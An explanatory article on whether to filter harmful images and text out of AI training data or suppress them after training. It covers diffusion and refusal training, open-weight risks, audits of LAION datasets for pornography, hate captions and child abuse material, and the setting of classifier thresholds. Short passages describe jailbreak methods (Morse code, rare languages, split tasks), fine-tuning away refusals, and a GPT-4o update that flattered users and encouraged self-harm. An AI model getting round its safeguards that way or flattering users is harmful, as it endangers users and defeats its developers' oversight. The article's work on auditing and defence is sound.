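# Filtering harmful material before training or suppressing it afterwards

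## What each approach changes in a model

Generative models learn to produce text or pictures by training on enormous collections of them. Much of this material comes from the internet, and some of it is violent, pornographic, abusive or useful for committing crimes. Developers can try to keep such material out of a model's output by filtering or suppression. Filtering removes selected examples from the data before training begins. Suppression is anything done after the main stage of training to stop a model from producing harmful material it has learned to produce.

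Some developers use both approaches. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and personal information from the training data, then training a separate safety model from the same starting point and merging what it learned into the final model. How much a developer should still rely on each approach depends on what it changes inside the model.

### One photograph on its way through training

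A program that collects hundreds of millions of captioned images from the web might pick up a news photograph of a medic bandaging a bleeding man after a bombing. The photograph is violent in that it shows blood and injury, but it also shows what a medic wears, how a bandage goes round an arm and what a street in that city looks like.

The developer can first delete the photograph during data curation, before any training. If the photograph survives, it goes into pretraining, the first and largest training stage. The model works through billions or trillions of examples and adjusts its weights, the numerical strengths of the connections inside it, to do slightly better on each. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, reports that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Pretraining produces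 a base model, and smaller training stages, together called post-training, then shape how it behaves. From here on, "fine-tuning" means further training of a finished model on a small dataset. The person doing it may be a customer or a stranger.

The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), on an image generator from the Chinese company Alibaba, shows where in the process a filter might remove the photograph. Eight filters run before the first pretraining stage. Most of them remove low-quality data, such as corrupt files, duplicates and captions that do not match their pictures. One is an NSFW filter, for images "not safe for work", a label that dataset builders use mainly for sexual material. Whether the photograph of a bleeding man counts as NSFW depends on how the developer defined the category. The model then goes through five pretraining stages, at resolutions rising from 256 to 2,048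 pixels, followed by training on a smaller and better set of images and then on human preferences. The scoring models listed for that last step rate qualities such as beauty, portrait quality and fidelity to the prompt, but not safety.

### How an image generator learns from it

Most leading text-to-image systems are diffusion models, as Zeng, Luo and colleagues note in *i1* (2026), a study of how to build one. A diffusion model starts from random noise, like the static on an untuned television, and gradually removes the noise until a picture remains. A text encoder converts the prompt into lists of numbers that represent its meaning. The denoiser, which removes the noise, uses those numbers as a guide at every step. To save computation, it usually works on a compressed form of the picture, and a third component, the autoencoder, converts between that form and the full image. *High-Resolution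 Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) introduced this design, which the Stable Diffusion models use.

Training consists of spoiling pictures on purpose and having the denoiser work out what the damage was. *PHAC* (2026), a paper on filling in the hidden parts of human figures, gives the standard form compactly. Call the compressed photograph of the medic $z_0$. The training program mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$:

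$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon$$

As the step number $t$ rises, $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from near 1 towards 0, and the photograph goes from almost intact to hidden by noise. The denoiser receives the noisy version $z_t$, the step number and the encoded caption $c$, and estimates the noise $\epsilon$. Its error is the squared distance between the estimated and actual noise, $\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) \rVert^2$, and the program adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce it. Many current models use a related objective, flow matching, but they too learn by turning noise back into training images.

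When the noise is heavy, little of the photograph remains visible, so the denoiser relies mostly on the caption. Over many such images, it learns what tends to appear alongside words like "wounded". The medic's photograph contributes one tiny adjustment to the denoiser, and deleting the photograph prevents that adjustment. If the developer deletes nearly all similar images, the denoiser has little from which to learn what an injury looks like.

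The text encoder in Qwen-Image-2.0 is a ready-made model that can process both text and images, and its weights stay frozen while the denoiser trains. So deleting a photograph from the image collection does not change what the encoder learned earlier from its own data.

Some image generators don't use diffusion. OpenAI (2025) describes the one inside GPT-4o as autoregressive, meaning that it builds an image piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence. Developers of either kind of model face the same choice between filtering out a harmful photograph before training and suppressing what the model learned from it afterwards, because both kinds learn from the examples left in the training data.

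### How a language model learns to refuse

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word or word fragment in its training text. If the text includes abuse, the model gets better at predicting abuse and therefore at writing it. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) points out that this follows directly from the training objective. The resulting base model has no settled habit of declining anything, so it continues a question about hurting someone in whatever way its training data make likely.

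Refusal training is post-training that gives a model the habit of refusing harmful requests. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes one version in detail. Annotators wrote prompts designed to draw out unsafe answers, using various topics and tricks (misspelling, role play, a false premise), and then wrote a safe answer to each. Meta trained the model on these pairs. After only a few thousand of them, it switched to comparisons, in which annotators looked at several of the model's answers to a hostile prompt and picked the safest. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and its scores guided further training of the main model. Meta also put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of prompts, collected the safer answers, and trained the model to give them without the instruction.

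Post-training does not undo a model's earlier training on hostile text. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) warns that safety training done only in post-training may therefore stay shallow, changing a model's behavior but leaving most of the underlying capability in place.

Suppression takes more varied forms in image models. *No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) lists several: blocking a prompt before generation starts, altering the text encoder, steering the denoising steps away from unwanted content, and concept erasure, which changes a trained model's weights so that it no longer depicts a chosen concept. All of them leave the training data unchanged. If a developer keeps the medic's photograph and later erases "blood", the model has already learned about blood before its weights are changed.

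### Why delete, and why keep

In 2022, OpenAI explained why it had filtered violent and sexual images out of the training data for its image generator DALL·E 2. It preferred to lose good images rather than let bad ones through, because a developer can teach a model new things later, but it is "much harder to make the model forget something that it has already learned". The company expected that, without the filter, the model would produce explicit images on request and perhaps occasionally in response to an innocent prompt.

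Filtering out too much is easier to repair than filtering out too little, because a developer can add knowledge to a model more easily than remove it. If a filter deletes pictures of medics and the finished model draws bandages badly, the developer can train it on more pictures of bandages. Alibaba's team has partly automated this kind of repair. When Qwen-Image-2.0 fails because it saw too few examples of something, a retrieval system helps to assemble more for the next round of training. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude from earlier experiments that knowledge is difficult to remove once a model has absorbed it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) adds that a developer could train deleted material back in fairly efficiently, while an outsider would find this expensive.

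All this assumes that the filter works. Letting harmful images through is the kind of mistake that OpenAI described as hard to reverse. Casper and colleagues note that a developer may discover that a filter is poor only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again.

Meta, by contrast, excluded some sites heavy in personal information from Llama 2's pretraining text but did not otherwise filter it, leaving in toxic documents (about 0.2% of the total, by its own classifier). It did so partly because a model trained on hate speech is easier to adapt to detect hate speech, and partly because it expected such a model to need fewer examples during safety training. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) similarly argues that toxic text gives a model a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which post-training can then target. On this view, a model trained without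 abusive text has no good way to detect abuse in its own output.

Meta's other reason was the risk of "accidental demographic erasure", the loss of material by or about particular groups because a filter mistakes it for abuse. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), which documents a large web collection, cites evidence that automatic classifiers cause this problem and that lists of forbidden words remove legal and medical writing. The collection's compilers decided to identify adult pages by their web addresses alone. Filtering images has a similar problem, because removing the medic's photograph for its blood also removes the bandage.

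Meta has changed its approach since 2023. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes removing sites known to contain adult content and sites ranked as harmful under the company's own safety standards. Filtering by site is much coarser than judging each document.

The two sides disagree partly because they have different harms in mind. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, argues for filtering because, for example, a model that lacks the knowledge to make a bomb is of little use to a bomber even if it never refuses. Knowledge here means precise information that a model may lack. Hate speech is closer to a propensity, a tendency to behave in some way, because a model needs no secret information to be abusive. Pictures can involve both, since a model has to learn how a wound looks, but putting one into an image that nobody asked to be violent is a tendency.

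The concern that filtering makes a model worse at recognising harmful material also matters less for image generators than for chatbots, because a chatbot has to judge the requests it receives, while an image generator can leave that judgement to other models. OpenAI filtered DALL·E 2's training data using classifiers that had been trained on the kinds of violent and sexual images they were meant to remove.

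### Open and closed weights

Leaving the judgement to other models works only while the developer controls those models. Users can reach a closed-weight model only through the developer's service. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* checks the text of a request before generation, any image the user supplies, and the finished picture before showing it. The developer can also watch for misuse, ban accounts and withdraw a bad release. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version.

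An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and alter. Casper and colleagues describe the control a developer gives up by releasing one. Users can switch off external checks with no effort, and nobody can monitor what they do on their own machines. They can also fine-tune the model to remove its refusals or add new abilities. The developer cannot recall the model, because copies persist after the original disappears from a hosting site. Altered open-weight image diffusion models have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

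For an open-weight release, the only safeguards that count are those in the weights. EleutherAI concludes that suppression after training is plausible only where users go through an interface that the developer monitors. Llama 2 is an odd case because Meta left toxic text in the data and told users to deploy the model only after substantial safety training, yet released the weights to people who could skip or undo that training.

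The distinction between open and closed models is not sharp, because some companies that keep their weights private still sell fine-tuning. Researchers have used such services to weaken a model's safeguards, although the developer can at least inspect the training data that customers upload.

### Four tests of the result

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Examples in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* include writing the request in Morse code, asking in a language that is rare in the training data, and splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking questions. Researchers usually measure jailbreak resistance by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests with which the model complies. Filtering and suppression should fail differently on this test, because a prompt can get past a refusal but cannot draw out information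 the model never had, unless the prompt supplies it.

A model that doesn't write abusive text may also be unable to recognize it, so generation and recognition need to be measured separately. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) does this by counting how often a model generates toxic text and testing whether it can identify toxic text written by others.

A test of demographic balance measures which groups of people a filter removes along with the harmful material. For example, a violence filter that discards most photographs from a city at war would also discard most images of the people who live there. Researchers can count how often different groups appear in the data before and after filtering, or check which groups the finished model depicts when a prompt doesn't specify one. Stranisci and Hardmeier, in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, found little earlier research on how text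 filters affect groups vulnerable to discrimination.

Recovery by fine-tuning matters most for models with open weights. EleutherAI tests for it using models that are identical except that some were trained on data filtered to remove text related to biological weapons. The researchers fine-tune the filtered models on 300 million tokens (words or fragments of words) from scientific papers on the removed subject, then check whether their scores return to those of the unfiltered model. This fine-tuning is adversarial because it is meant to restore what the developer removed. A benign version uses ordinary Wikipedia text to find out whether a safeguard fails even without an attack. EleutherAI does not expect any filter to survive unlimited training on good data, and Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning will undo any model's safeguards. The useful measure is therefore how much data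 and computing an attacker needs.

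## Auditing an image-text dataset for harmful material

A developer choosing between filtering and suppression first needs to know how much harmful material the training data contain. Outsiders can rarely check this because most companies keep their image collections private. The main exceptions are LAION-400M and LAION-5B, which the non-profit LAION released in 2021 and 2022. Researchers have audited both repeatedly. The results matter beyond research because the Stable Diffusion models were trained on parts of LAION-5B.

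### How LAION chose its images

LAION wanted an open counterpart to the private dataset used to train CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well a caption fits a picture. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe in *LAION-5B* how they built the larger set. They started from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web whose recent monthly snapshots each hold around 3 billion pages. They extracted links to images that had alt-text, the written description that screen readers read aloud to blind people, and used that text as the caption. They downloaded the images and discarded very small files and captions of fewer than five characters.

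CLIP did most of the selection. It turns a picture into a list of numbers $u$ and a caption into a list $v$ of the same length, and its training pushes the two lists for a matching pair to point in similar directions. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. LAION kept English image-text pairs that scored at least 0.28 and other pairs that scored at least 0.26. This removed around 90% of 50 billion candidates and left 5.85 billion. About 2.32 billion of those have English captions and form the subset LAION-2B-en. The earlier LAION-400M had a stricter cut-off of 0.3, which 413.9 million pairs passed.

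This filtering keeps images whose captions match them, subject to any biases in CLIP, so a pornographic photograph with an accurate pornographic caption passes as easily as the photograph of the medic.

LAION tried to filter out illegal images, again using CLIP. It left offensive ones in so that researchers could study them. It also attached scores from two classifiers, one for sexual images and one for other inappropriate content, such as depictions of harm. The first classifier marked 3% of the images as NSFW. Schuhmann and colleagues recommended the dataset for academic research only, and warned developers not to rely on the scores to make a subset safe enough for a product.

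LAION distributes links, captions and scores, and each user downloads the images from the original websites. It can therefore withdraw its list but not the copies people have already made. The available contents also change as pages disappear, so two audits of the same dataset may cover somewhat different images. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used a copy made in September 2022 that contained only 90.7% of the original pairs.

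### Searching LAION-400M

LAION released LAION-400M with a search page, and users soon complained about the results. In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) entered ordinary words for women, family relations and nationalities, and got pornography, including depictions of rape. But search results can misrepresent a dataset, and this page ranked images with CLIP, which might have been linking innocent words to sexual pictures that were rare in the data.

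To rule that out, they downloaded the full list of captions and links, pulled out every caption containing a chosen word, and counted how many of those entries also had one of seven terms, such as "porn" or "xxxx", in the caption or the web address. They then checked how LAION's own NSFW tag classified the entries that did.

| Word in caption | Captions found | With a listed term | Of those, tagged NSFW by LAION |
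|---|---|---|---|
| Desi (South Asian) | 34,516 | 11,782 (34.1%) | 164 |
| Latina | 37,769 | 10,658 (28.2%) | 918 |
| Nun | 16,766 | 2,761 (16.4%) | 273 |

These figures are rough, although they look damning beside LAION's estimate that less than 1% of the images were NSFW. The seven search terms included "hot" and "adult", and if the search accepted parts of words, "hot" would also have matched "photo" and "hotel". Such false matches may explain some of the NSFW tag's apparent failures. Birhane and colleagues themselves called for much more sophisticated methods than string matching. The audit did establish that the dataset contained explicit images, that harmless queries led to them, and that LAION's tag did not reliably mark them. It also found harmless pictures with obscene captions, which a check of the images alone would miss.

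LAION accepted at least part of the audit's findings. Schuhmann and colleagues cite the audit as a reason for the improved tagging in LAION-5B. They also argue, correctly, that such an investigation is possible only because the dataset is open, and the auditors have said the same.

### Hate speech in the captions

The next audits measured how common hateful captions were. In *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) compared LAION-400M with LAION-2B-en to find out whether larger datasets are worse. They randomly sampled 100,000 captions from each of the 32 files in LAION-400M and the 128 files in LAION-2B-en, for totals of 3.2 million and 12.8 million. They then ran the captions through pysentimiento, an open-source text classifier trained to detect misogyny and racism.

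Pysentimiento gives each caption three probabilities: that it is hateful, that it targets a specific person or group, and that it is aggressive. The Hate Content Rate is the percentage of captions whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold $P$. The researchers mostly report the version that counts a caption if any of the three does so:

$$\mathrm{HCR}(P)=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big(\max\{p_{\text{hateful},i},\,p_{\text{targeted},i},\,p_{\text{aggressive},i}\}>P\big)$$

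Here $N$ is the number of captions in the sample, and $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. At a threshold of 0.5, the rate was 0.298% for LAION-400M and 0.344% for LAION-2B-en, an increase of about 15%. The paper's abstract gives a more cautious figure of "nearly 12%", which compares the bottom of LAION-2B-en's confidence interval with the top of LAION-400M's. At the 0.344% rate, LAION-2B-en would contain around 8 million such captions.

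I would trust the difference more than the level, a careful reader might say, and the examples in the paper bear this out.

One caption that jokingly begs readers to make a man burn his trousers scored 0.517 for aggression, enough to count. With rates this low, small errors matter a great deal. A classifier that wrongly flagged three harmless captions in every thousand would report 0.3% for a dataset with no hate in it. The comparison between the two sets still holds if the classifier errs equally often on both. A file-by-file comparison also found clearly higher averages in LAION-2B-en for all three kinds of score.

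It is unclear whether size caused the increase. Two datasets are too few to establish a "scaling law", and these two differ in more than size. Birhane and colleagues point out that LAION had relaxed the CLIP cut-off from 0.3 to 0.28, and they suspect that the larger collection drew more heavily on low-quality parts of Common Crawl, but they tested neither explanation. Still, the results show why an auditor has to sample the collection that the developer will actually use. Applying even the upper estimate from LAION-400M to the larger set would have predicted at most 7.1 million bad captions, while the direct sample implied about 8 million.

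A companion paper, *Into the LAION's Den* (2023), examined whether filtering by LAION's NSFW score would remove these captions. A classifier computes the score from the image alone. LAION recommended discarding images that score 0.5 or more, and reported 96.1% accuracy on a hand-labelled test set. The NSFW score correlated weakly with the score for hateful captions (0.227) and even less with the score for aggressive captions (0.076).

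The share of captions that scored above 0.5 for hatefulness was 6.25% beside images that the filter would remove and 0.24% beside images that passed. But far more images pass, so if the filter removes about 3% of all images, the share that LAION tagged as NSFW, more than half of the hateful captions remain. Some of the worst captions described sexual violence against women and accompanied inoffensive pictures. A filter that checks only the pictures leaves those pairings in place, and an image generator learns what words mean from the pictures beside them. Birhane and colleagues therefore recommend filtering images and text together.

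### Hash matching and the withdrawal of LAION-5B

Sampling works for material that turns up a few times in a thousand, but not for material that turns up once in a million. With child sexual abuse material (CSAM), it is also the case that nobody may lawfully collect the images to look at them.

Hash matching avoids both problems. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes of known abuse images, so an auditor can compare fingerprints without viewing any pictures. A cryptographic hash changes completely if the file changes at all, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, stays similar when somebody resizes or compresses the picture. It catches more copies, but can also match unrelated images if the auditor sets the matching threshold too loosely. Neither kind can find an abuse image that is not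 yet on a list.

In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) applied both kinds of hash to LAION-5B for the Stanford Internet Observatory, and used classifiers and similarity searches to find further candidates for outside organisations to verify. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*, the audit found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside parties validated 1,008. That is roughly one suspected instance per 1.8 million pairs, so a random sample of 100,000 images would most likely have contained none. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that the researchers did not view abuse content. They reported the matches to child-protection organisations in the United States and Canada.

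LAION withdrew its datasets on 19 December 2023, the day before the report came out. LAION (2023) stressed that it had only ever offered links, had developed and published its own filters for illegal content, and had zero tolerance for such content. It later complained that it had heard of the findings from a journalist one day before publication, although Stanford had known of them for weeks or months, and that this delayed the clean-up. The complaint has some force, because people who find security flaws normally tell the affected organisation first. However, 404 Media found messages showing that LAION's leaders had known since 2021 that such material might get into their datasets.

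Others disagreed about who should have checked the images. O'Brien and Hadero (2023), in *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures*, quote the director of Common Crawl, who considered it LAION's job to scan the data it took. Stability AI, which develops Stable Diffusion, said it hosted only filtered versions of the model and had not released the older version at issue. Thiel wanted people who had built training sets from LAION-5B to delete or clean them, and hosting platforms to stop offering the older model. The company Runway removed that model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, from the hosting site Hugging Face the following year, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). By then many people had copies on their own computers, which the removal did not affect.

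### What the re-release removed

In August 2024, LAION (2024) published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion pairs. It had obtained more than 16 million hashes from Britain's Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, and more from Thiel. It compared these with hashes of its own images, computed in early 2023 originally to stop attackers from swapping in false pictures. The comparison led it to remove 2,236 links, including the 1,008 from the Stanford report. It also removed links to private information about children that Human Rights Watch had reported.

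LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound on the links to potential abuse material known to its partners, because many of the links were probably dead. It uses the figure to rebut claims that the true number ran to many thousands, but the method can't support that rebuttal. The removal relied on exact hashes, so a resized copy of a known image could escape unless it was among those Thiel had supplied, and no list covers images that the organisations have never seen. The figure is a good upper bound on how many of the matched links still worked, but it is closer to a lower bound on the total number of links to abuse material in the dataset.

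LAION acknowledged that even state-of-the-art filters could not guarantee protection from such material on their own, and urged other dataset builders to obtain hash lists from expert organisations. It also released a stricter edition that leaves out most sexual images (about 176 million pairs), and continued to advise against using either edition for commercial products.

### Newer collections

DataComp CommonPool, released in 2023 as a follow-up to LAION-5B, contains 12.8 billion pairs from the same web archive. Its builders applied NSFW filters to both images and text, and supplied software that blurs faces by default. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited the dataset for personal information in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*. They estimate that the face detector missed at least 100 million images of real faces and that at least 136,000 images show people's résumés. They also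 found credit card and passport numbers. The detector's recall, the share of faces it caught, was about 90% in the builders' own test, which is not especially bad, but missing a tenth of the faces in a dataset this large still leaves a very large number of images. A violence or nudity filter that misses a small share of harmful images would also leave many of them in the dataset, which is a good reason to audit the data after filtering as well as before.

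Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026), in *MONET*, built a smaller collection of 103.8 million pairs, almost half of them from LAION. They first dropped 1.29 million images that were missing from the stricter edition of Re-LAION-5B. They then ran three NSFW classifiers on the remaining images from all sources and discarded any image that at least one classifier flagged. This removed another 1.19 million images, about 1% of what was left, including an unknown number of false positives. As a final check, they inspected the 100 images in the collection most similar to a small set of NSFW images and found nothing harmful.

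This result is encouraging, but it does not give the rate of harmful images. Estimating that requires a random sample. If $n$ randomly chosen images contain no harmful ones, the true share could still be as high as about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. After ten thousand clean images, it could still be 0.03%, or about 31,000 harmful images in a collection the size of MONET.

For private training data, the public has to rely on what companies disclose. In 2025, Amazon reported hundreds of thousands of suspected abuse images in its training data, according to a Bloomberg investigation carried in The Star (*Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training*, 2026). Amazon removed the images before training. Google and OpenAI also scan their data and have reported suspected material. Anthropic said that it searches its training data too but has not reported any such material from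 it. The American clearing house for such reports said the numbers from companies other than Amazon were very small.

The gap is weak evidence of whose data are worse. Amazon said it deliberately set its matching threshold so loosely that a high percentage of the matches were false, and it gave no information about where the images came from, so investigators could not act on the reports. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* describes how, for months, journalists and politicians took 380,000 of these reports as evidence of a flood of AI-generated abuse images, when none of them concerned AI-generated material. A count of hash matches is hard to interpret without the threshold, the size of the collection and some check on how many matches were real.

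### From the data to the model

A good audit can show how common a kind of material is and identify known illegal items for removal. Predicting what a model will learn from the rest is much harder. The best evidence that it is possible concerns gender. Girrbach and colleagues used automatic classifiers to label nearly 200 million people in LAION-400M, then counted how often men and women appeared with particular words in the captions. A linear fit to those counts accounted for 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion models. That link is strong, but gender is visible in a very large number of pictures, and there is no comparable result for rare material.

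In *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps*, Birhane and colleagues tried to connect hateful captions to model behaviour. They compared two CLIP models of identical design, one trained on LAION-400M and the other on LAION-2B-en. Each model matched 597 portraits to one of eight labels, which were "human being" and seven offensive alternatives, such as "criminal" and "animal". The first model chose "human being" for 18.6% of the portraits and the second for 9.4%. The share of Black men labelled "criminal" rose from 14% with the first model to 77.4% with the second, and the share of Black women rose from 21.2% to 41.3%. Yet the second model did slightly better on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, so a developer who looked only at that score would have seen an improvement.

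The test is artificial because seven of the eight available answers are insults. It also uses only one model per dataset, so it cannot separate the effect of hateful captions from that of other changes. Hateful captions became about 15% more common while one of the errors became more than five times as common, and no one could have calculated the second increase from the first.

Thiel was similarly careful about the abuse images in LAION-5B. In his report, as quoted by 404 Media, he acknowledges that a model can produce such imagery by combining what it has learned about sexual activity with what it has learned about children. The illegal images probably add some influence, and repeated copies may reinforce the likeness of particular victims, but Thiel could not measure how much in his audit. Testing this directly would require training two otherwise identical generators, one with the images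 and one without, which no researcher could lawfully do.

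## Building a filter and setting its threshold

An audit can show that a dataset contains harmful images, but removing them requires a classifier that scores every image and a threshold above which an image is discarded. For DALL·E 2's filter, OpenAI reused a method from its earlier image generator, GLIDE.

### From a written rule to a first classifier

The company began with a written specification of what belonged in each category. Labellers need one because the categories have no natural boundaries. For the photograph of the medic, they need to know whether blood is enough to make it violent, or whether somebody must be hurting somebody else. If the specification leaves this open, two labellers may mark the photograph differently, and the classifier will be trained on both labels.

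OpenAI then gathered a few hundred positive and negative examples for each category. Positives are hard to find among hundreds of millions of unlabelled images, and *GLIDE* (2021) describes one solution. To find violent objects, the team used CLIP to search the dataset for images matching words such as "weapon" and "violence". The same approach turned up very few hate symbols, perhaps because the sources of the data had already removed them. So the team collected pictures of swastikas and Confederate flags through a search engine and trained a simple classifier on those.

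The way a team finds its first examples limits what the filter can recognise. A search for "weapon" returns mostly guns and knives, so a classifier trained on the results may let through a photograph of someone beaten with bare fists. A test set gathered by the same search would not reveal this failure.

### Choosing which images to label

A classifier trained on only a few hundred examples performs poorly, and labelling random images improves it slowly. If 3% of a dataset is harmful, a labeller looks at about 97 harmless images to find three harmful ones. Active learning uses the current classifier to pick the images that people label next. OpenAI used two versions of active learning, one to reduce false positives and one to reduce false negatives.

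To reduce false positives (harmless images that the classifier flags), the team set the threshold low enough to flag nearly every violent or sexual image, along with a great many harmless ones. Labellers then reviewed the flagged images, and their corrections were used to train the classifier on harmless images it had confused with violence or sex. Because most of the flagged images were harmless, this also limited how much harmful material the labellers had to see. But it did little to reduce false negatives (harmful images that the classifier misses), because those images never reached a labeller.

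To find the harmful images its classifier missed, OpenAI used cross-validation. It split its labelled images into parts, trained a classifier on all but one part and tested it on the part left out. It repeated this with hundreds of versions of the classifier and learned which harmful images a classifier tended to miss when it had not trained on them. It then searched the unlabelled collection for the missed images' nearest neighbours, the pictures with the most similar numerical descriptions, and had people label them. For example, if the classifier keeps missing wounds in black-and-white photographs, the search finds more black-and-white photographs of wounds.

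The search has to start from a harmful image that somebody has already labelled. If the labelled set contains no examples of a kind of violence, the search has no starting point for finding similar images. Active learning is therefore much better at fixing a filter's known weaknesses than at finding unknown ones.

Wrong labels can do as much damage as missing ones. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes a related tool, a classifier that checks finished pictures for "racy" content. OpenAI first labelled a training picture unsafe if its prompt was suspicious, but suspicious prompts often produced harmless pictures. To correct the labels, it used a Microsoft service to score the pictures for raciness. It found the service's yes-or-no verdicts unreliable, so it ranked the pictures by score, checked 1,024 by hand and chose its own cut-off. With the cleaner labels, the false-positive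 rate on one test set fell from 16.9% to 9.6%, and the share of racy pictures caught on another rose from 83.0% to 89.8%.

Some pictures were harmless except for one small area. The team made training examples of this kind by pasting racy images over a fifth of the area of harmless ones. It also pasted harmless images into the same places, so that the classifier could not just learn to spot pasting. Of 64 difficult pictures, many with small offensive areas, the original classifier caught one, while the final version, which also examined three overlapping crops of each picture, caught 50. The same difficulty arises for a violence filter when a street scene has a body in one corner.

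### Where to put the threshold

Lowering the threshold raises recall, the share of harmful images that the filter catches, and usually lowers precision, the share of removed images that are harmful. OpenAI favoured recall because it is easier to teach a model something new than to make it forget something it has learned. The filter removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of what it removed did not violate the company's content policy.

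That sounds like a bad filter, but it can be the right result for someone who fears one error much more than the other. Suppose that keeping a harmful image costs $k$ times as much as losing a harmless one. If an image has a probability $p$ of being harmful, the expected cost of keeping it is $pk$ and the expected cost of removing it is $1-p$. The developer should remove it when

$$p>\frac{1}{1+k}$$

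If keeping a harmful image is $k = 19$ times as bad as removing a harmless one, the filter should remove every image with more than a 5% chance of being harmful, and most of the images it removes may well be harmless. Choosing $k$ is the hard part, because it depends on whether the lost images are easy to replace.

Developers tend to choose a threshold by checking what it keeps and what it removes. *DataComp* (2023) describes a caption filter that scores seven kinds of offensive language, including threats, insults and sexual explicitness, and discards an image-caption pair if any score exceeds 0.1. Some NSFW captions still got through, but a lower threshold greatly increased the number of false positives. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) took its training images from LAION-Pop, a subset of LAION-5B, and kept only those with an NSFW score below 0.2. That threshold is much stricter than the 0.5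 LAION recommends, but it still kept over 90% of the subset.

A developer can also fix the share of documents to remove. *Apertus* (2025), on an open language model, describes using toxicity classifiers for nine languages and removing the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each. This quota makes the loss predictable and avoids comparing scores across languages, but it is the same however much toxic text a language contains. If 1% of a language's documents are toxic, at least four-fifths of those removed are harmless, and if 10% are toxic, at least half of the toxic documents remain.

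### What the error rates mean for a billion images

LAION trained an NSFW classifier on about 682,000 images. Schuhmann and colleagues tested it on 1,000 hand-checked images from each of five classes. Three of the classes counted as NSFW (pornographic photographs, pornographic drawings and "sexy" pictures) and two as safe (ordinary drawings and neutral images). The classifier caught 96.45% of the NSFW images and wrongly discarded 7.96% of the safe ones.

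In a hypothetical collection of a billion images, of which 3% are NSFW, a filter with those rates would catch 28.9 million of the 30 million NSFW images and miss about 1.1 million. It would also discard 7.96% of the 970 million safe images, or 77 million. Only about 27% of the 106 million images removed would be NSFW.

The general formula, where $\pi$ is the prevalence (the share of images that are NSFW), $r$ the recall and $f$ the share of safe images wrongly discarded, is

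$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

With the same classifier and different prevalences, a billion images give these results:

| NSFW share of the data | NSFW images left in | Safe images removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 36,000 | 79.5 million | 1.2% |
| 1% | 355,000 | 78.8 million | 11% |
| 3% | 1.1 million | 77.2 million | 27% |
| 10% | 3.6 million | 71.6 million | 57% |

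The number of safe images lost hardly changes between rows, because nearly all the images in every row are safe. On LAION's test set, where 3,000 of the 5,000 images were NSFW, the same error rates give a precision of about 95%. A developer who looked only at that test would expect to lose few safe images. To reach 50% precision at a prevalence of 3%, the classifier could wrongly discard no more than about 3% of safe images. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the limit is about one in a thousand.

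The filter is still useful because, in the 3% example, it cuts the share of NSFW images from one in 33 to about one in 840. Whether that is rare enough depends on how few examples a model needs to learn from, which a developer cannot work out from error rates.

These figures illustrate the arithmetic but don't describe what happened to LAION-5B, because they come from LAION's first classifier. LAION then switched to a simpler one that works from CLIP's description of each image. The first classifier would have flagged more than 10% of the images in the example, while LAION reports that it detected 3% of its real collection as NSFW. The final classifier must therefore have wrongly flagged at most about 3% of safe images. LAION's 3% is the share of images flagged, including mistakes, so the true share of NSFW images may be higher or lower.

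Prevalence also affects how to read a single score. A classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples scores material as if half of it were harmful. If it gives an image a 0.9 probability of being NSFW, the odds are 9 to 1 in its training mix. In a collection where 3% of images are NSFW, the odds fall to $9\times 0.03/0.97$, or about 0.28 to 1, which is a probability of 22%. A threshold that looks too high may be reasonable after this correction.

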